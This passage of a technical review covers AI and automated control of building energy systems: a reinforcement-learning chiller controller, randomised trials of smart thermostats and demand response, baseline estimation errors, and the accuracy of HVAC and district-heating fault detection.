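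### A sensor error the controller learned to correct

The team could detect drift in the plants' temperature sensors remotely. When only one chiller runs, the water leaving it is the water in the common supply pipe, so the two temperature readings should almost match. They did not. Automatic checks caught many other data problems, but the team found others only through close monitoring or after the plant had fallen back to conventional control. A checklist from the first site made the data review at the second much quicker.

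The controller also corrected for one such error unaided. The supply water had to stay at or below 45°F according to the sensor in the common pipe, and the controller aimed to get as close to that limit as possible. The chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher, so a chiller setpoint of 45°F gave a reading of 43°F in the common pipe, which was colder than necessary. The controller learned from the data to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the common pipe reading to 45°F.

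The software found the mismatch and removed the extra cooling without a technician's visit, which is evidence against the idea that a person has to correct every faulty sensor. But it learned only the difference between the two readings, not which one was right. If the chiller's sensor was 2°F too high, the water was at 45°F and the correction had no downside. If the common pipe's sensor was 2°F too low, the building received water at 47°F while the BMS showed that the limit was satisfied. Warmer water removes less moisture from the air, so the rooms could have become more humid. A technician with a calibrated thermometer could tell the two cases apart in minutes.

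### Whether it is reinforcement learning

Writers often cite Google's data-centre system as an example of reinforcement learning (RL) outside the laboratory. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) counts the two chiller plants as a field case but not Google's data centres. Rawat would want a public primary source showing that Google used an RL controller rather than predictive control before counting the data centres too.

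The caution is reasonable, since Google's posts describe forecasting and selection and do not mention deliberate exploration. But Luo and colleagues, many of them from Google and DeepMind, call their RL algorithm similar to the data-centre one, and Gao describes the work as RL. The label matters for human checking because a controller that explores depends more heavily on the limits people have written.

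### Later systems

*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, concludes that evidence from real deployments has not kept pace with the algorithms. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues in which RL trained on existing records saved 14–21% of energy in a working data centre. Gao said in the interview that Merck, a drug company, had reported a 16% saving from Phaidra's first trial at one of its chiller plants. He also called Google an anomaly for the quality of its data. Some of Phaidra's customers did not record their sensor data, and others deleted it after 90 days, so sites need considerable preparation before any AI can run.

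Trane has since moved towards products meant to need less of this work. In a 2025 announcement, Trane Technologies advertised cuts of up to 25% in heating and cooling energy costs, with no additional equipment or staff. The company may well have automated some of the work its engineers did by hand for Luo and colleagues, but "up to 25%" is a maximum and cannot be compared with the averages measured in that study. Trane Technologies (2026) also reported savings of up to 19% in early testing of a new predictive controller, with field trials as the next step.

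A Google executive said in Network World's *Q&A* (2026) that the company's latest computing systems are all liquid-cooled, so savings from 2016 to 2018 may not carry over to them. Liquid cooling also has to respond faster. Phaidra (2026) describes AI computers whose power can jump from idle to maximum within seconds, while conventional control takes three to five minutes to respond because it waits for the coolant to warm up. Phaidra's RL controller responds to the computers' power use instead, in under ten seconds. The company reports that in tests at working data centres, the controller reduced temperature overshoots by 75–80% compared with well-tuned conventional control. This result concerns temperature, and Phaidra says steadier temperatures will make lower energy use possible. No operator could approve commands at that speed, so people can check such a controller only by setting its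 limits beforehand and examining its record afterwards.

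## Randomised trials of automated heating, cooling and demand response in homes

Most field trials of AI control compare the same building under one controller and then another. Homes allow a stronger test because there are enough of them for researchers to randomly assign the automation to some households and not others. With several hundred households in each group, the groups will be similar in insulation, family size and habits, including habits nobody measured. If their energy use then differs by more than chance would explain, the automation is the likely cause.

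Without random assignment, differences between people who choose a device and those who don't can distort the result. If households that buy a smart thermostat already used 8% less energy than their neighbours because they are careful about switching things off, comparing buyers with non-buyers would show an 8% saving even if the thermostat did nothing. Statistical corrections only partly solve this problem. *Go for the Silver?* compares several of these corrections with results from randomised trials of electricity pricing and demand response. Methods that matched similar customers or compared changes over time tended to underestimate the effect, and another common method tended to overestimate it.

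Researchers can assign a device at random, but they cannot make people use it. They therefore report two different figures, the effect of being offered or encouraged to use something and the effect of using it:

effect of use = effect of encouragement ÷ increase in the share of households using it

If encouragement leads 25% of households to switch on a feature, and the encouraged group as a whole uses 2% less electricity, the feature reduces electricity use by 8% (2% ÷ 0.25) in the households that responded. This assumes that the encouragement did not change electricity use in the other 75%.

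### Smart thermostats in place of ordinary ones

Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022, revised 2024) analysed two experiments in Northern and Central California in *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*. Recruiters approached people in shopping centres and at festivals. All the volunteers had expressed interest in a smart thermostat, but only a random half were offered one, with free professional installation. PG&E, the utility behind the trial, calls this a "recruit-and-deny" design in its *Smart Thermostat Field Assessment*.

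The researchers had energy data for 1,385 households over 18 months in 2012 and 2013, including more than 16 million hourly electricity readings. Installers fitted the thermostat in 73% of the homes assigned to get one. Residents programmed their own schedule and could change the temperature by phone. The device learned how quickly the house warmed and cooled and showed residents how their settings compared with those of similar households, but it did not choose the setpoints.

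Using the thermostat reduced electricity use by an estimated 0.09% and raised gas use by an estimated 1.7%, but neither effect was distinguishable from zero. Both estimates adjust for the homes that never had the device installed. The 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the standard errors, range from a 3.9% saving to a 3.7% increase for electricity, and from a 2.2% saving to a 5.6% increase for gas.

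Engineering estimates for these homes had predicted savings of 1.3% on electricity and 4.0% on gas. The trial contradicts the gas prediction. It cannot rule out the electricity prediction, because 1.3% is well inside the interval, although Brandon and colleagues write that their most detailed estimate rejects that prediction too. Manufacturers had advertised much larger savings, from 10% to 23% of heating and cooling costs. One of them calculated its figure against a thermostat left at a constant temperature all day, which is not how most people use theirs.

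The thermostats did seem to cut electricity use, by 4.0%, on the 18 days when the utility asked all its customers to save power. But alerts from the state's grid operator had no clear effect, and the researchers tested many subgroups, so one favourable result could be due to chance.

### What residents did with the settings

The thermostats of 372 households also recorded 3,967,558 system events, such as temperature readings and changes of setpoint. Most residents programmed a schedule on the day of installation, and the schedules were economical. The average setpoint was 78.8°F (26°C) for cooling and 64°F (18°C) for heating, compared with the 78°F and 68°F recommended by the U.S. Department of Energy. But residents overrode their schedules an average of 1.7 times a day, usually to make the house warmer in winter or cooler in summer.

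Brandon and colleagues conclude that this behaviour undid the predicted saving. Households that scheduled more setpoints than the median used 8% less gas than the control group, and the top tenth used 19% less. The tenth of households with the most overrides used about 32% more than the control group.

This evidence is weaker than the main result because the researchers did not randomly assign households to program their thermostats carefully or to leave them alone. People who override often may simply like a warm house. Households with few overrides did not use significantly less gas than the control group, which does not fit the explanation well. The researchers also had no record of how the control group used its old thermostats. If those residents were already turning the heating down by hand when they went out, a smart thermostat could save little more gas, however few overrides there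 were.

### Automatic response to prices in Ontario

Most households in Ontario pay time-of-use prices, which vary by time of day. In the summer of 2019, electricity was most expensive from 11 a.m. to 5 p.m. on weekdays. The thermostat maker Ecobee added a feature that cools the house before prices rise and then raises the setpoint by 1–4°F (0.6–2.2°C), depending on how strongly the customer wants it to act. *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices* (Blonz, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with people who had owned their thermostats for at least a year. The analysis covered 2,133 thermostats. Ecobee sent emails and phone notifications encouraging the owners of 1,319 thermostats to sign up for the feature, and did not contact the owners of the other 814.

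About 80% of the encouraged households enrolled in the software update, but only 28% had the price feature running. Set-up included questions about the name of the electricity company and the type of tariff, which many people skipped or could not answer. More than 90% of the province's households were on time-of-use prices, so most of those who dropped out at this stage could probably have used the feature. Encouragement raised the share of homes using it by an average of only 24 percentage points over the trial because some people signed up late.

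| Average change in peak hours | Effect of encouragement | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|
| Setpoint | +0.40°F | +1.68°F |
| Compressor running time | −1.73 minutes per hour | −7.28 minutes per hour |
| Gap between actual and preferred temperature | +0.05°F | +0.21°F |

Over the six peak hours, using the feature cut the air conditioner's running time by about 44 minutes, or 88% of the control group's average. The 95% interval is about 30 to 58 minutes, so the reduction was certainly large, but the 88% is imprecise. Encouragement alone cut running time by about 10 minutes, or 21%. The 21% is the better guide for a utility planning an email campaign, while the 88% is more relevant to a household deciding whether to switch the feature on.

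The estimated effect of using the price feature assumes that encouragement worked only through that feature. This assumption is somewhat doubtful, because the update contained four other features and 701 encouraged households enrolled without activating the price response. If the other features also saved energy, the estimate is too high. But running time fell mainly in the hours when electricity was expensive and hardly changed at night, so most of the effect probably came from the price response.

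Blonz and colleagues had no electricity meter data, so they converted running time into energy by assuming typical air conditioners. They estimated a saving of 1.6–2.2 kWh, or 22–29 Canadian cents, per summer weekday.

The loss of comfort was small on average, but the third of households most often at home spent the daytime about 0.5°F (0.3°C) further from their preferred temperature. The rest had no measurable loss. Part of this difference arises because the researchers counted no discomfort in any hour when the sensors detected no movement. That is reasonable for an empty house, but someone lying ill in a room without a sensor would also count as absent.

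### Why one trial found a saving and the other did not

More than 90% of the Californian households paid a price that depended on how much electricity they used, not when they used it, so moving consumption from the afternoon to the morning saved them no money. In Ontario, this shift lowered the bill. The feature shifted consumption automatically, so households didn't have to remember the price timetable.

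The comparisons also differed. The Californian trial compared a new smart thermostat with the home's existing thermostat. In the Ontario trial, both groups already had smart thermostats, so it measured the effect of adding one feature. That feature changed the setpoint automatically, whereas the Californian device mostly made it easier for residents to raise or lower it.

The trials also measured different quantities, so their results hardly conflict. A saving of 1.6–2.2 kWh on each of the 93 hot weekdays in an Ontario summer adds up to 150–200 kWh. The Californian homes used about 10,000 kWh a year, so the same saving there would have been 1.5–2% of annual use. The interval around the Californian estimate was too wide to detect a saving that small. A real 88% cut in one appliance's running time for six hours a day can therefore have little effect on the annual total.

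### What an override means

An override can be a mistake. Someone who comes home to a hot house may set the thermostat to 60°F, hoping to cool it faster. A typical single-speed air conditioner then cools no faster, but it keeps running long after the room is comfortable. In other cases, the resident has information that the software lacks. Some Californian households scheduled a heating setpoint of about 55°F (13°C) for the morning, when they left, and overrode it at a different time each evening. They were probably overriding it when they got home, and a fixed schedule could not have matched their varying return times.

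The Ontario records suggest that many overrides responded to real conditions. In data from 2018, before the new feature existed, indoor temperatures rose away from the residents' preferred level in the minutes before an override. Detected movement also jumped, as it would when people come home. A motion sensor could supply part of this information automatically, but it would not detect, for example, that a visitor has a fever.

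People overrode the thermostat during peak hours on about 5% of summer days, and on more than 6% of days above 80°F (27°C). The override rate covers households with and without the feature, so it includes people overriding their own schedules. It is often taken as a sign that people accepted the automation, but better evidence is that only 76 of 1,151 enrolled households turned the feature off after set-up. Another 100 had chosen a setting at enrolment that disabled it. During an override, the setpoint returned to roughly where it would have been without the feature, so the energy saving probably disappeared for those hours.

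Every override towards comfort is a failure if the only goal is to save energy, but if the system is meant to give residents what they want, the override corrects a setpoint that was wrong for that hour. Software that learns from overrides has to distinguish a lasting preference from a single unusual evening, and asking the resident is often the easiest way to do this.

Residents can tell that a room feels wrong but usually not why, and neither trial randomised technicians' visits to measure how much an expert's check would add. Based on the Ontario trial, Blonz and colleagues estimate that with 100,000 free thermostats in the province, the feature would cut late-afternoon demand by 8–11 MW if 24% of households activated it, and by 17–23 MW if 50% did. An installer could achieve much of that extra reduction by taking a few minutes to enter the tariff during the visit.

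### Acting automatically or asking people to act

Demand-response programmes are meant to reduce electricity use at particular times, called events, when the grid is short of power. Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2025) randomised the timing of events for households in three programmes. One was fully automatic, one let people control their appliances through an app, and one required them to do everything by hand. The automated homes reduced consumption five times as much as those where people had to act. Among the homes where people had to act, having the app made no difference.

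Random timing gives a reliable estimate of the reduction within each programme. The comparison between programmes is less certain if their households differed, for example in the number of large appliances, but a factor of five is hard to explain that way. The gap also fits the experience of Google's operators, who grew tired of typing in recommended settings by hand. Requiring approval for every action loses most of the response, while the Ontario results show that automatic action keeps most of it even when residents can cancel.

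People do respond to requests, though, particularly in an emergency. *Who heeds the call to conserve in an energy emergency?* (2026) compares 3,036 Michigan households that received an emergency appeal with 9,221 control households, all with smart thermostats. The Michigan households' estimated response was smaller than the estimate from the utility's overall gas data, so being able to turn the heating down from a phone does not seem to have made people more willing to do it. However, the appeal covered a whole state at once and was not randomised.

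Payment can also produce a large response. *Measuring Large-Scale Energy Demand Flexibility* (Bernard, Metcalfe and Schein, 2026) reports on a British programme that paid customers to use less energy during 16 events in the winter of 2023–24. The researchers randomly assigned 2.6 million customers to receive encouragement to sign up and 119,999 to a control group. Demand during events fell by 23.1% among those who took part because of the encouragement, and by an estimated 28.1% among all participants. The gap suggests that people who would have joined anyway responded more strongly, and that the average reduction per new customer would be smaller as a programme expands beyond its keenest customers. Two of the three researchers work for the energy company that ran the trial, and the third is a consultant to its research centre.

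### Errors in the baseline

The researchers measured the British programme's effect against a random control group, but the programme paid each customer for reductions from a predicted baseline. A control group shows the average reduction but not what any one home would have used, so individual payments have to rely on a prediction, which can be wrong.

A common method averages a home's use in the same hours on recent days without events. It then adjusts for the weather by comparing the hours just before the event with the same hours on the earlier days:

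baseline = earlier peak use + (pre-event use today − earlier pre-event use)

Suppose a home usually uses 2.5 kW in the peak hours and 1.5 kW just before them. On an event day with the same weather, the thermostat cools the house in advance, which raises the pre-event use to 2 kW. The formula adds the extra 0.5 kW to the baseline, as if hotter weather had caused it, which gives 2.5 + (2 − 1.5), or 3 kW. During the event the meter reads 2 kW, so the home is credited with a reduction of 1 kW. Without the event it would have used 2.5 kW, so the real reduction is 0.5 kW, half the credited amount.

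The method can also understate reductions. *Spillover as a cause of bias in baseline evaluation methods* (Todd, Cappers and colleagues, 2019) tested it on a randomised trial of high prices during 23 events in Sacramento, California, using a baseline from the four days with the highest use among the previous five suitable days. On average, the method detected only 46% of the true reduction among customers who had volunteered for the prices, and 39% among those the utility had enrolled automatically.

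Much of the shortfall arose because customers also used less electricity on ordinary days, which the formula uses to calculate the baseline. If a family reprograms its air conditioner for every weekday afternoon, its peak use might fall from 3 kW to 2.5 kW on ordinary days and to 2 kW during events. The baseline would then be 2.5 kW, and the formula would credit only half of the real 1 kW reduction. Among the volunteers, this effect accounted for 0.26 kWh per hour of the average error of 0.33. A baseline calculated from days before the programme started cut the average error to 0.10 kWh per hour, but its errors on individual events were still large.

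Todd and colleagues point out that controls which respond only to events may reduce these savings on other days. Automation could therefore remove one cause of under-crediting, while pre-cooling adds a cause of over-crediting. An operator who already raises credits to offset under-crediting would then make the over-crediting worse.

Similar homes that are not taking part usually give a better estimate of a home's baseline, the power it would have used without demand response, than the home's own past use does. Sievers and Roozbehani (2026), in *A Generalized Synthetic Control Method for Baseline Estimation in Demand Response Services*, tested both approaches on 50 homes, using meter data with simulated batteries added. The best method using only a home's own history had a mean squared error of 0.72, compared with 0.14 for the best existing method using similar homes. Their own method gives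 each of 299 other homes a weight, chosen so that the weighted total matches the home's past use. For example, if two other homes have weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and are using 2 kW and 3 kW, the baseline is 2.4 kW.

This reduced the error to 0.13, and adding recent readings from the home and the others reduced it to 0.08. The last improvement may be hard to achieve in practice because, once an event has started, the home's recent readings already include its response. The software has to replace them with its own predictions, and errors can build up over a long event.

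Programme managers can check the total reduction without site visits by leaving a random few per cent of homes out of each event. The difference in energy use between these homes and the rest gives the average reduction, and shows whether the individual baselines are too high or too low in total. A site visit is more useful when one home's figures look odd, perhaps because the owner has installed a battery or an electric car charger that the baseline does not include.

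### When every home switches back on

Cutting electricity demand during a demand response event can cause a larger peak afterwards. Suppose 10,000 homes each have an air conditioner that draws 3 kW and runs a third of the time. They switch on and off at different moments, so together they draw about 10 MW. After a three-hour event, all the homes are warm. If every thermostat returns to its old setpoint at once, all the air conditioners start together and draw 30 MW. Software can avoid most of this surge by bringing the homes back at random times over an hour or two, but some homes then stay warm for longer.

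The Ontario trial showed no large rebound in the evening. From 5 to 7 p.m., the air conditioners still ran about 2.8 minutes per hour less than the control group's, though this result was borderline. The estimated change in running time overnight was close to zero, but its interval includes an increase of up to 23 minutes in total. Hourly averages would also miss a surge that lasted only a few minutes. The trial found a short, sharp increase at 6 a.m., when the thermostats cooled the houses in advance of the morning price rise. Such an increase could strain a grid if hundreds of thousands of homes followed the same timetable, though not if only a few hundred did.

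Grid operators need to predict these shifts in demand as well as the reductions. NESO, which operates Britain's electricity system, is collecting data to model household flexibility through a project called CrowdFlex. In the project's randomised trials, customers earn money for increasing demand during some events and reducing it during others. An engineer who knows the local network has to limit how many homes may resume their electricity use at the same time, because a street's transformer can overload even when national demand is manageable.

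### People who depend on heating or cooling

Average comfort figures give little information about the homes where a mistake would do the most harm. A 2°C rise that is a nuisance to a healthy adult may be dangerous for a frail person in a heatwave, but the thermostat records the same temperature in both homes. The Ontario sample consisted of people who had bought a smart thermostat and agreed to share their data, so it may have included few residents at high risk.

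The usual protection is a right to opt out. In a British heat-pump trial described by National Grid, suppliers switched heat pumps off remotely in up to 22 events, and households could refuse before or during each one. Households in another group switched off their own heat pumps. Events covered as wide a range of winter temperatures as possible, which matters because a house cools fastest on the coldest days. But opting out only protects people who notice the problem and can act on it. Someone with dementia may do neither, and a low override rate could then be mistaken for satisfaction.

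Programmes can reduce this risk by asking about health needs at enrolment, excluding some homes from events and setting a temperature limit that ends an event automatically. But if the thermostat is in a cool hallway and the resident spends the day in a sunny bedroom that is 4°C warmer, an event could end too late even though the software applied the limit correctly. The installer can check for this by asking where the resident usually sits and measuring the temperature there.

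## Operating records of fault detection and predictive maintenance

Most operating records from fault detection and diagnostics (FDD) software contain only the software's warnings, not what technicians found on site. They therefore cannot show how often the software is right or how much the technicians add. The best evidence on accuracy comes from smaller datasets in which someone inspected the equipment, introduced faults on purpose or kept good service reports.

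### From readings to a warning

The simplest fault detection and diagnostics (FDD) software applies rules written by engineers. The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a set of rules for air-handling units, derived from mass and energy balances. When a unit's heating and cooling valves are both closed, its supply air should be about as warm as its mixed air, plus perhaps 1°C from the fan. If the mixed air is at 15°C and the supply air is at 20°C, that leaves 4°C unexplained, and software with a threshold of 2°C reports a fault. The heating valve may be leaking, or one of the two sensors may be wrong.

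Statistical methods compare readings with their usual variation. NIST uses one for the boxes that regulate the air supply to individual rooms. Suppose a room's temperature normally varies around its setpoint with a standard deviation of 0.5°C. A single reading 1.5°C too high may only mean that somebody opened a door. An average error of 1.5°C over a whole day is very unlikely to be chance, so the software reports it.

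Machine-learning methods often learn what normal operation looks like and report departures from it. Roelofs, Guevara Bastidas and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations*, used a neural network called an autoencoder, which compresses a set of readings and then tries to reconstruct them. They trained it on normal operation, so it reconstructs unfamiliar combinations badly. A set of readings counts as abnormal if its reconstruction error is larger than 99% of the errors in training. About one in a hundred sets of readings from normal operation will therefore be counted as abnormal, or more than one a day when readings arrive every ten minutes. To allow for this, the software keeps a counter that goes up by one for each abnormal set and down by one for each normal set. For one group of substations, it issued a warning when the counter reached 12,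 which takes at least two hours.

Engineers can read a rule and see why it produced a warning, but rules only cover faults that somebody thought of. An autoencoder can react to almost any change in the readings, including harmless ones such as a new pattern of use.

Predictive maintenance adds an estimate of how long the equipment can keep running. Suppose the temperature gap across a chiller's heat exchanger is 1.0°C in January, when the tubes are clean, and has grown steadily to 1.6°C by July. If the tubes need cleaning at 2.0°C, a straight-line forecast puts the cleaning in November. This works for fouling that continues at the same rate, but not for an electronic board that fails without warning, because there is no trend to extend.

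### 18 million records of reported faults

The largest collection of FDD results comes from a project led by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. For *Empirical Analysis of the Prevalence of HVAC Faults in Commercial Buildings*, Crowe, Chen and colleagues (2023) obtained records from six software providers and one large building owner, usually covering at least a year. The data cover more than 60,000 pieces of equipment and about 90 types of fault. The published results describe 3,660 air-handling units and 53,865 terminal units, the boxes that supply air to individual rooms or zones. They exclude 7,974 rooftop units, as well as chillers, boilers and pumps. The providers used 1,563 names for faults, which the researchers reduced to 182 by hand.

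The share of units on which the software reported a fault at least once, and the share of days on which the affected units had it, describe how widespread the fault is. For example, if 10 of 40 units report a frozen sensor, each on 73 days of the year, the fault affects 25% of units and is present in them on 20% of days. A day counts in full even if the fault lasts only an hour.

On an average day, the software reported at least one fault on 40% of air-handling units and 30% of terminal units. The most common fault in air-handling units was a supply-air temperature that did not match its setpoint, which 55% of units had at some point. Among terminal units, 46% had an abnormal room temperature and 46% had a faulty room-temperature sensor at some point.

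Crowe and colleagues list 21 types of fault that affected at least a fifth of the air-handling units. Five were sensor faults, three concerned valves and three concerned dampers. Six types were both common and persistent, and five of these concerned sensors, setpoints or control sequences. This supports the researchers' recommendation to calibrate sensors regularly. They give no overall percentage for sensor or control faults. Counting all setpoint faults as control faults would overstate the share of control faults, because a missed setpoint may have a mechanical cause, such as a jammed valve or a chiller plant that delivers warm water.

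It is often hard to tell a fault from a symptom in these records. *What We Learned From Analyzing 18 Million Rows of Commercial Buildings' HVAC Fault Data* (Crowe, Chen and colleagues, 2022) classed 4 of the 21 common fault types as abnormal behaviour and the other 17 as faults in a particular component. The 2023 paper, which used the same data, classed 12 as abnormal behaviour. A figure for "component faults" therefore depends heavily on how researchers classify the fault types.

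Buildings can produce more fault warnings than anyone could investigate separately. A building had an average of 245 different faults a month, although large buildings pull this average up, and the middle half of buildings had between 27 and 274. Berkeley Lab's *How Faulty are Commercial Buildings?* describes an office with 183 air-handling and terminal units that produced 98,234 daily fault records in a year, or about 270 a day. A hospital produced about 1,200 a day.

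Most warnings come from a minority of units. A third of the air-handling units accounted for 80% of the days with a fault, and the same was true of terminal units. One cause can also produce several warnings. For example, a damper stuck open may trigger one warning about outdoor-air use and another about mixed-air temperature. An operator who groups the warnings by unit can therefore shorten the list considerably before anyone goes to inspect the equipment.

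### Reported faults and real ones

All these figures count faults that software reported. For most of the equipment, nobody checked whether the faults were real. Crowe and colleagues note that a communication problem can look like a frozen sensor, and that a unit may never report a faulty carbon dioxide sensor because it has no such sensor.

Ebrahimifakhar, Chen and colleagues (2022) inspected two shops for *Field measurement-based validation of fault diagnostics for commercial building HVAC systems*. The shops had 49 rooftop units between them, all monitored by one fault detection and diagnostics (FDD) tool. In one shop, the tool reported 27 faulty carbon dioxide sensors, but the inspectors found that none had ever been installed. They also found faults that the tool had missed, and others of kinds it did not look for. The problems on site included loose fan belts and stuck dampers. Two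 buildings are too few to estimate an error rate.

The overall results of the site visits are more favourable. Crowe and colleagues report from preliminary results that the software data gave a generally accurate view of how common faults are. Later inspections covering six software providers also found good overall agreement, though the software reported some false faults and missed some real ones.

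Fault detection software can get the total number of faults about right even when many of its individual warnings are wrong. Suppose 20 of 100 units have a leaking valve, and the software reports leaks on 20 units but is right about only 12 of them. Its 8 false alarms offset the 8 leaks it missed, so it correctly estimates how common leaks are, but 8 of a technician's 20 visits would be unnecessary.

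### Accuracy on labelled faults

Tests in which researchers introduce the faults themselves give clearer error rates. In one trial, researchers ran two commercial tools and a version of the NIST rules on 75 days of data from air-handling units, some from test facilities and some from simulations. On 47 days, the unit had a fault such as a stuck damper, a leaking valve or an outdoor-temperature sensor that was off by 4°F (2.2°C).

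The tools detected a fault on 70–94% of the faulty days, but they also reported one on 36–86% of the 28 sound days. The tool with the highest detection rate also had the highest false alarm rate, so its warnings did little to distinguish faulty days from sound ones.

These false alarm rates are probably higher than an owner would get from a well-configured installation. The vendors had a description of each system but used their default thresholds on equipment they had never worked with. Some warnings on days when the researchers had introduced no fault may also have been about real, minor problems. The trial is a fair indication of what can happen when nobody adjusts a tool for unfamiliar equipment.

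Finding the cause of a fault was harder than detecting the fault. The tools gave a correct diagnosis on 51–66% of the faulty days and a wrong one on 13–21%. The scoring was generous, because a diagnosis counted as correct if the true cause appeared anywhere in the tool's list. For one leaking heating valve, a tool produced three warnings that together listed twelve possible causes, from undersized coils to a failed fan.

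Real equipment often has several faults at once, which makes diagnosis harder than in this trial, where each day had at most one. More labelled data are now available for such tests. Berkeley Lab's *LBNL Fault Detection and Diagnostics Datasets* covers faults of different severity in seven kinds of system, including chiller and boiler plants, using data from simulations, laboratories and real buildings.

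Language models could help by reading fault warnings together with manuals and records of past repairs, but none of the nine papers on fault detection that Neubauer and colleagues reviewed tested a language model in live operation. Six used past field data, two used laboratory or user tests, and one used only simulation.

### Why most warnings about rare faults are false

Even an accurate tool produces mostly false warnings when the fault is rare. Suppose a company monitors 1,000 units, and 2% of them have a certain fault. The software detects 95% of the faulty units and wrongly reports 5% of the sound ones:

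| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty units | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Sound units | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All units | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

Only 19 of the 68 warnings (28%) are correct. Units without faults produce more warnings than faulty ones because they are 49 times as numerous.

Better detection would barely increase the share of warnings that are right. If the software found all 20 faulty units, that share would be 29%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% instead would raise it to 66%. A developer who wants to save technicians' time should therefore reduce false alarms first, unless a missed fault is dangerous.

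The result also depends on how common the fault is. On an average day, 40% of air-handling units have some reported fault. If the same share of units were faulty here, the same software would produce 380 correct warnings and 30 false ones, so about 93% of its warnings would be right. Operators can therefore trust the same tool much more when it reports a common problem, such as a missed setpoint, than when it reports an imminent compressor failure.

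An error rate should also be stated with the period it covers. In the example, a 5% false alarm rate means 49 wasted investigations a year if the check is yearly, but about 49 false warnings a day if the software repeats it daily. Many of the daily warnings would probably be about the same units.

### What a technician's visit adds and costs

In the example, technicians find 19 faults in 68 visits, or one fault for every 3.6 visits. Srivastava puts the cost of a visit at $750 to $1,500, so each fault found costs about $2,700 to $5,400 before any repair. This is too much for a slightly leaking valve but may be cheap if the fault would have stopped a hospital's cooling. The cost falls if a technician checks several units on one trip.

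Without the software, inspecting units at random would take 50 visits for each fault found. Warnings that are wrong 72% of the time still reduce the number of visits by a factor of about 14, so the software can be useful even when most of its warnings are false.

Many warnings don't need a site visit. An up-to-date equipment list would have removed all 27 warnings about the missing carbon dioxide sensors. An operator can also command a valve from the BMS and watch how the temperatures respond. Crowe and colleagues report that many warnings still need some manual investigation, particularly those that describe abnormal behaviour without naming a part.

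If the supply air is too warm with the heating and cooling valves both closed, a technician on site can check the sensor with a calibrated thermometer. If the sensor is accurate, the technician can feel whether the pipe beyond the closed heating valve is hot. The technician may also find a loose belt or a blocked filter that no sensor monitors.

Among 27 organisations using FDD, the median annual labour cost was $15,000 per building, compared with $4,000 in software fees. The labour figure covers visits and the time spent reading and sorting warnings. Unnecessary maintenance can also use energy, and the fault detection model in *Choosing an energy-efficient software architecture for building system diagnostic support* (2026) counts that energy as waste caused by false alarms.

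### District heating faults found before the customer called

District heating offers some of the best recent field records, because customers call when they are cold and the utility logs the repair. Each building has a substation, where heat passes from the network into the building's own pipes. Roelofs and colleagues published data from 93 substations run by one utility, including 73 faults that service staff had confirmed and corrected.

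The researchers tested their autoencoder on the 55 faults that seemed suitable for early detection and on 65 weeks of normal operation. It detected 60% of the faults before the customer reported them, by an average of 3.9 days. At this setting, 92% of its warnings concerned a real fault. They chose some of the model's settings using the same faults, so the results may be somewhat better than they would be on new faults.

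The 92% also depends on the test having almost as many faults as normal weeks, and Roelofs and colleagues warn that real operation would give a lower figure. Their data allow a rough estimate. The result implies about 3 false alarms in the 65 normal weeks, or 4.6%. The substations averaged 1.5 incident reports a year, so about 3% of weeks have one. In 1,000 weeks of operation, the software would give 17 correct warnings and 45 false ones, so about 28% of its warnings would be right, the same as in the example with 1,000 units. Three false alarms are too few for a precise rate, and some may be real faults that no customer noticed, but a utility should expect a figure much closer to 28% than to 92%.

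A simpler version of the model detected 66% of faults at substations with one manufacturer's controls but 35% at those with another's. The second group had shorter records, and a smaller share of its faults were of kinds that the existing sensors reveal well. Roelofs and colleagues trained each model on its own substation's history. A newly connected substation has no such history, so the software is least reliable during that substation's first winter.

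In one case, somebody had left a hot-water controller in night mode, and the target temperature fell from 65°C to 10°C. The software detected the change about 24 hours before the customer complained, and correctly flagged the target temperature. In another, a failing pressure regulator repeatedly cut the flow to almost nothing. The warnings began three to four days before the customer called, which is enough time to order a part. For a faulty pump that was slow to fill a storage tank, the software gave about ten hours' notice. It flagged the falling tank temperature, but a person had to work out that the pump was the cause.

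### Choosing which heating installations to inspect

Bugajski, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) used records from a utility in Aalborg, Denmark, for a larger study, *A Physically Informed Changepoint Score for Fault Prioritisation in District Heating*. They analysed 648 cases that ended in a fault report and 874 without one. They ranked the installations rather than trying to decide which were faulty, so that the utility could inspect the most suspicious ones first.

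The ranking relies on a simple relationship:

heat delivered = constant × water flow × temperature drop

An installation that normally cools the water by 30°C needs twice the flow to deliver the same heat if a fault reduces the temperature drop to 15°C. The method looks for sudden changes in flow and temperature drop, and ranks an installation highest if the flow rises and the temperature drop falls. A ranking based only on the probability and direction of a change was modestly better than a random order. Adding the size of the change and how unusual it was for that installation made the ranking much better.

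Utilities already look for installations with a low temperature drop. Bugajski and colleagues combined this method with their own and tested the result on 965 cases from the same season, 91 of them with a reported fault:

| Order of inspection | Inspections to find half the reported faults | Inspections to find 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Combined ranking | 59 | 218 |
| Lowest temperature drop first | 77 | 355 |
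| Random | about 480 | about 870 |

The first 59 inspections would find 46 faults, more than three for every four inspections. The next 159 inspections would find another 36, or one for every 4.4 inspections. A utility with a limited budget would be better off stopping partway down the list and accepting that some faults will remain until customers report them.

These numbers would be worse in daily use, because the data for each faulty case ended on the day the fault was reported, when it was fully developed. The researchers also chose the mix of faulty and other cases, and in a whole city a much smaller share of installations would develop a new fault in any week. They tested the ranking against service records, and nobody inspected installations because of it. Some of the apparent errors may be real faults. In one installation without a report, ranked 300th, the flow rose and the temperature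 drop shrank, as they did in the reported faults.

The study shows that waiting for complaints wastes energy. In faulty cases, the strongest rise in flow came a median of 11 days before the fault was reported. In cases with clear changes in both flow and return temperature, the water returned 16°C warmer after the change, and about half of it delivered no heat, a median of 1.2 cubic metres per installation per day. These figures measure the waste before a repair, and measuring the saving would require data from the weeks after it.

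### Faults that look normal to the software

Software that learns from an installation's own history cannot easily detect a fault that was there from the start. Roelofs and colleagues give the examples of a wrongly configured controller and an outdoor-temperature sensor in the wrong place. They recommend catching such faults with checks at installation or automatic commissioning.

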